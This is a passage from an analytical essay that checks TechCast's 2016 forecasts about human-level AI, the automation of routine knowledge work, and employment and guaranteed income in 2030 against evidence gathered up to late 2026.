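| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
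| Erdil | 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Legg | 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |

TechCast's date was conventional in 2016 and is still within the range of informed opinion. The institute's panel would even consider it early, but there are signs that the panel is too cautious about the near future. It also predicted how AI would do by the end of 2026 on a test run by METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median panelist expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

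### What AI's results in mathematics say about 2040

The strongest evidence that the 2040 forecast for human-level AI is too late comes from mathematics. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

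Olympiad problems have known solutions that talented teenagers can find in a few hours, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had been unsolved since 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026.

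Experts had not expected this so soon. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey of the institute's panel, asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. Bazir gives their answers as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, but it happened little more than a year after the survey. Events with a 20% chance do happen, so this one result does not show that the panel's forecasts are poor. Together with the METR result, though, it suggests that experts have been underestimating the pace of progress.

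This may not extend to general AI. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, which gives developers a reliable training signal and lets a system discard its failures. A manager deciding whether to close a factory gets no such signal and may not know for years whether the decision was right. Chess offers a precedent, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. Today's systems are far more general, and the same models also write software and discuss medicine. But the best agents still fail more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid remote work.

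The answer therefore depends on what "comparable to humans" means. If general AI has to match an ordinary person at most mental tasks, 2040 now looks too late, probably by a decade or more. If it has to outperform skilled professionals in every non-physical occupation, 2040 is a reasonable central guess, because one persistent weakness is enough to delay it. Including physical work would make the date later still, because household robots are far from general use, but TechCast's version of general AI covers only mental abilities.

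Halal's own writing suggests an even stricter definition. In the jobs paper he argued that advanced AI may solve tough problems but cannot provide vision, purpose, imagination or values. In the 2026 essay he assigns perception, data and knowledge to machines, and emotion, belief, purpose and free will to the "human spirit". The 2016 slides do not make clear whether he meant that AI comparable to humans must have these human qualities or only perform as well as people do. If it must have them, then on his view general AI will not arrive in 2040 or later, but if equal performance is enough, a system without any of them could qualify.

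## Routine work by 2025 and jobs in 2030: the forecasts of 2016 and after

TechCast's panel forecast when routine work would be automated, though the 2040 date for general AI did not come from the panel. According to Halal's slides of May 2016, weak AI would replace routine knowledge work about 2025, plus or minus six years (2019 to 2031), with an eventual world market of about $700 billion. The slides do not define "replace". The jobs paper that Halal and colleagues published that December adds a threshold of 30% of such work.

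### Tasks, hours and jobs

It is still unclear whether the 30% threshold refers to tasks, working hours or jobs. In an office where clerks do ten kinds of task, AI might take over three that used to fill 15% of their time. If the manager uses the free time to clear a backlog and dismisses nobody, AI has replaced 30% of the tasks, 15% of the hours and none of the jobs. Depending on the measure, the office would fulfil the forecast, get halfway or show no progress.

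The best data on tasks come from the United States. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. For two in five tasks, more than 20% of the workers who did the task used AI for it, but the share was never above 70%. AI now helps many workers with a large share of tasks, but that is far from replacing 30% of them, because a clerk who drafts a letter with ChatGPT is still doing the task. Clerical and administrative workers, who are closest to what TechCast had in mind, used AI less than predictions based on its abilities implied. Bick and colleagues suggest modest technical skills and rules on compliance and privacy as reasons.

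The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, and that it assisted with 6.3% of all work hours. The same survey asked users how much longer their work would have taken without AI. Based on their answers, AI saved 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.4% in late 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. In business and financial occupations, the savings reached 3.2% in early 2026, about twice the level of a year before.

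These are shares of all work, whereas TechCast's forecast covers only routine knowledge work. Even if every saved hour had been routine knowledge work, 2.2% of all hours would equal 30% of that work only if it made up about 7% of all hours worked. The jobs paper put routine work of all kinds, including factory work and driving, at 35% of the labour force. The survey misses some automation because it covers only generative AI and only people in employment, which leaves out the work of those who have already lost their jobs to AI. But these omissions would have to be very large for the 2025 forecast to be correct.

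### What 53 experts expected for 2030

The jobs paper also reports a survey in which 53 TechCast experts forecast how the labour force would divide in 2030 in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The experts first read a briefing and two short essays, one hopeful and one alarmed.

The briefing took most of its starting figures from the United States, where routine jobs fell from 56% of employment in 1982 to 44% in 2012. TechCast added creative work and unemployment, then adjusted the shares to total 100%, which left routine work at 35%. Scaling every figure down in proportion would have given about 39%, so the 35% starting figure is partly a judgement.

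The experts also read a McKinsey finding that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations, but could automate at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of them. The briefing described trials of guaranteed income in Canada, Namibia and India, and a Swiss referendum that rejected the idea. It estimated that paying every US adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2 trillion, "almost as much as the entire Federal budget", but federal spending in 2016 was nearly $4 trillion.

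| Category | 2012, background data | 2030, experts' mean | Standard deviation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex manual work | 19% | 18% | 5 | −1 |
| Routine work | 35% | 17% | 8 | −18 |
| Service and knowledge work | 34% | 31% | 9 | −3 |
| Creative work | 4% | 15% | 12 | +11 |
| Guaranteed minimum income | 0% | 8% | 11 | +8 |
| Unemployment | 8% | 11% | 6 | +3 |

The experts expected routine work's share of jobs to fall by about half. In the American figures, that share had fallen by 12 percentage points in 30 years, or 0.4 points a year. Their forecast requires it to fall by one point a year from 2012 to 2030, two and a half times as fast.

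Under a heading about routine work, Halal and colleagues put total job losses at 22%, but only 18 percentage points of that come from routine work. Another three come from service and knowledge work and one from complex manual work. The 22% is also a gross loss, because it leaves out a gain of 11 points in creative work. All four kinds of work together fall from 92% of the labour force to 81%, a net loss of about 12% of jobs.

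The paper calls this result "Muddling Through" and describes it as having relatively few net job losses. That seems too optimistic, because the paper treats a guaranteed income as an alternative to unemployment. The experts were therefore forecasting that 19% of the labour force would be without work in 2030, up from 8%.

The experts also disagreed a great deal. For guaranteed income, the mean answer was 8% and the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, was 11 percentage points. Nobody could answer less than zero, so the answers cannot have spread evenly on both sides of the mean. If 35 experts had said 0% and the other 18 had said 23%, the mean and standard deviation would have been about the same, although no expert expected 8%. The real answers were probably more varied, but the experts disagreed about whether governments would adopt the policy at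 all, which the mean doesn't show. Their answers about creative work had a similar spread. They agreed most about complex manual work, which they expected to stay much the same.

The definition of creative work is also inconsistent. The briefing puts management and the arts under service and knowledge work, but the results section lists managers and artists among creative workers. Reclassifying managers could produce much of the forecast gain in creative work without any change in what people do.

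As remedies, 56% of the experts chose better education and training, 45% chose help for entrepreneurs and innovators, and 18% chose lower taxes and less regulation. The published list of options does not include a guaranteed income, although the paper relies on one to keep unemployment tolerable.

### Halal against Kolber and Davies

Halal wrote the hopeful essay. He argued that automation had always cut costs and freed people for work that nobody had foreseen, and that AI would do the same. In his view, AI could automate knowledge but not vision or purpose, and customers would always want some human contact. He thought service and knowledge work could grow to 50–60% of the total by 2030, far above the panel's 31%. He gave a 20–30% chance of a boom with full employment, though elsewhere in the paper he expected global unemployment to pass 10%, possibly for years.

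Jonathan Kolber, who wrote a book on life after automation, and Owen Davies, a TechCast editor, replied that employers pay for results and do not care how a machine gets them. They argued that narrow AI could devastate the job market by replacing particular functions, without general AI. They pointed to software that wrote sports reports, diagnosed illness and found mathematical proofs, and said some of this work would count as creative if a person did it. New occupations would do little to help displaced workers, they said, because machines would learn the work before people could retrain, and few people had the talent for high-level creative work. They expected employment to fall by at least 20%.

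Even if machines lack purpose, as Halal argued, it does not follow that employers need millions more people to supply it. A company with 10,000 clerks does not need each of them to provide a vision. Halal suggested that people unsuited to creative work could take complex manual jobs, but the panel expected that category to shrink slightly.

There is a better economic case for his optimism. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the economist Alex Imas argues that as people get richer, they spend more on things whose value depends partly on a human being, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and live performance. When farming mechanised, 40% of the American workforce left the land and the economy kept growing, because people spent their higher incomes on other things. A similar shift in spending could create jobs even if AI became as imaginative as people, but only if ordinary people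 share in the higher incomes, which Kolber and Davies doubted.

### What AI leaves to people

Halal expanded his side of the argument in the book *Beyond Knowledge*, which Conversational Leadership dates to 2021. In a 2022 interview with the Visioneers Network, he divided the mind into an objective part, which perceives, remembers, solves problems and makes decisions, and a subjective part, made up of emotions, values, beliefs and vision. He said computers were automating the objective part, which would push people's attention towards the subjective part. He makes essentially the same division in his January 2026 essay.

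Halal's estimate of job losses later grew, and in Kosmos Journal's *The Noosphere Is Here* he wrote that AI was "threatening to eliminate roughly half of all jobs". In 2016, TechCast's experts had considered fears of 40–50% losses too high, but the essay does not mention their lower figure.

The division is also hard to test. In AFCEA's *On Point*, Halal said that everything beyond knowledge is consciousness "by definition". If so, he can count anything new that AI learns to do as knowledge. Something like this may have happened with decisions. In 2016 he thought "tough choices" needed human qualities, but by 2022 he listed making decisions among the things computers are good at.

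A fairer test is whether AI can do work for which clients would otherwise pay a creative professional. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This favours Kolber and Davies. Halal can still correctly reply that a person had already decided what was worth making, because each project came with a brief. But one client can write briefs for many agents.

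AI can take over much of a task while the people who did it stay in work, as has happened in software. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) draws on a securities filing in which Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work. A tenth of 45 times the old output would be 4.5 times the old output, so the 90% share does not mean that engineers write only a tenth of what they used to. Similarly, AI could reach a 30% share of routine knowledge work by doing extra work that nobody did before.

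### Unemployment went the other way

TechCast's panel separately forecast, with 61% confidence, that unemployment in OECD countries would rise to 10% by 2021, plus or minus three years. The briefing for the 2030 survey included this forecast, which may have encouraged the survey's forecast of 11%.

Unemployment instead fell from an OECD average of 7.3% in 2014, the figure given in the briefing, to 5.3% in December 2019. According to the OECD, the rate jumped to 8.8% in April 2020 because of the pandemic and was back to 4.9% by July 2022. It reached a record low of 4.8% in June 2023 and stood at 5.0% in September 2026 (OECD, 2026). The average did not reach 10% before the forecast period ended at the end of 2024, even during the pandemic. Some countries, including Spain and Finland, were above 10% in April 2026, but the OECD (2026) listed five members at 3% or below.

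A low overall rate can hide losses in particular jobs. O'Reilly's round-up includes a Stanford study in which employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from its peak, while developers over 26 did fine. But Vanguard found that jobs and wages grew faster in the 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labour market, and a study of 25,000 Danish workers found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

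These results are compatible because a company that stops hiring beginners can leave its existing staff's pay and hours unchanged, and young developers are a small part of any national total. Goldman Sachs likewise thinks AI is holding back hiring more than it is destroying jobs. Employers cited AI as a significant factor in nearly 55,000 US layoffs in 2025, about one for every 3,000 workers.

The TechCast panel's occupational forecast requires a massive shift in the mix of occupations. The most relevant finding comes from Yale's Budget Lab, which found no such shift in the US between 2022 and 2025. But its data end before the much more capable agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the decade.

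### What 2030 and 2031 can still settle

| Forecast | Whose | Latest date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD unemployment reaches 10% | Panel | 2024 | Wrong |
| Global economic boom | Halal | About 2025 | Wrong |
| AI "takes off" | TechCast, according to Halal | 2027 | Right on a loose reading |
| Employment falls by at least 20% | Kolber and Davies | About 2030 | Open, with little sign of it |
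| Routine work falls to 17%, creative work rises to 15% | Panel | 2030 | Open, but hard to measure |
| OECD unemployment is 11% | Panel | 2030 | Open, but unlikely |
| Guaranteed income supports 8% of the labour force | Panel | 2030 | Open, but depends on the definition |
| AI replaces 30% of routine knowledge work | Panel | 2031 | Open |

In *From Doom & Gloom to Optimism & Hope*, an essay written around the turn of 2023, Halal expected AI to pass a "critical takeoff point" about 2025, plus or minus two years, and to help drive a global boom at about the same time. He credited the takeoff date to TechCast's forecasting but gave no threshold for takeoff. Use of AI grew very quickly in those years, but the world economy grew by only a little over 3% in 2025, about the same as the year before.

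The routine-work forecast could still come true by the end of 2031. Time savings from generative AI have risen by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate they would reach just under 5% of all US work hours by then. If they kept growing by a third each year, they would reach about 10.5%. That would equal 30% of routine work if routine work made up 35% of all hours and all the savings fell within it. It is unrealistic to expect all the savings to fall within routine work, but routine knowledge work is a smaller category than routine work as a whole, and agents that finish whole projects could increase the savings much faster than chatbots have.

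Unemployment of 11% looks much less likely. The OECD countries had 35.1 million unemployed people in April 2026, a rate of 5.0%, which implies a labour force of about 700 million. For the rate to reach 11%, roughly 42 million more people would have to be out of work in about four years.

No OECD country pays a guaranteed income to its whole population. Finland tried a basic income with 2,000 unemployed people in 2017 and 2018, then ended the trial. But the jobs paper also counts means-tested payments, which go only to people with low incomes. France had a national scheme of that kind from 2009, and Spain introduced one in 2020. By that definition, guaranteed income existed before TechCast asked about it, and the 0% in the 2012 column was already wrong.
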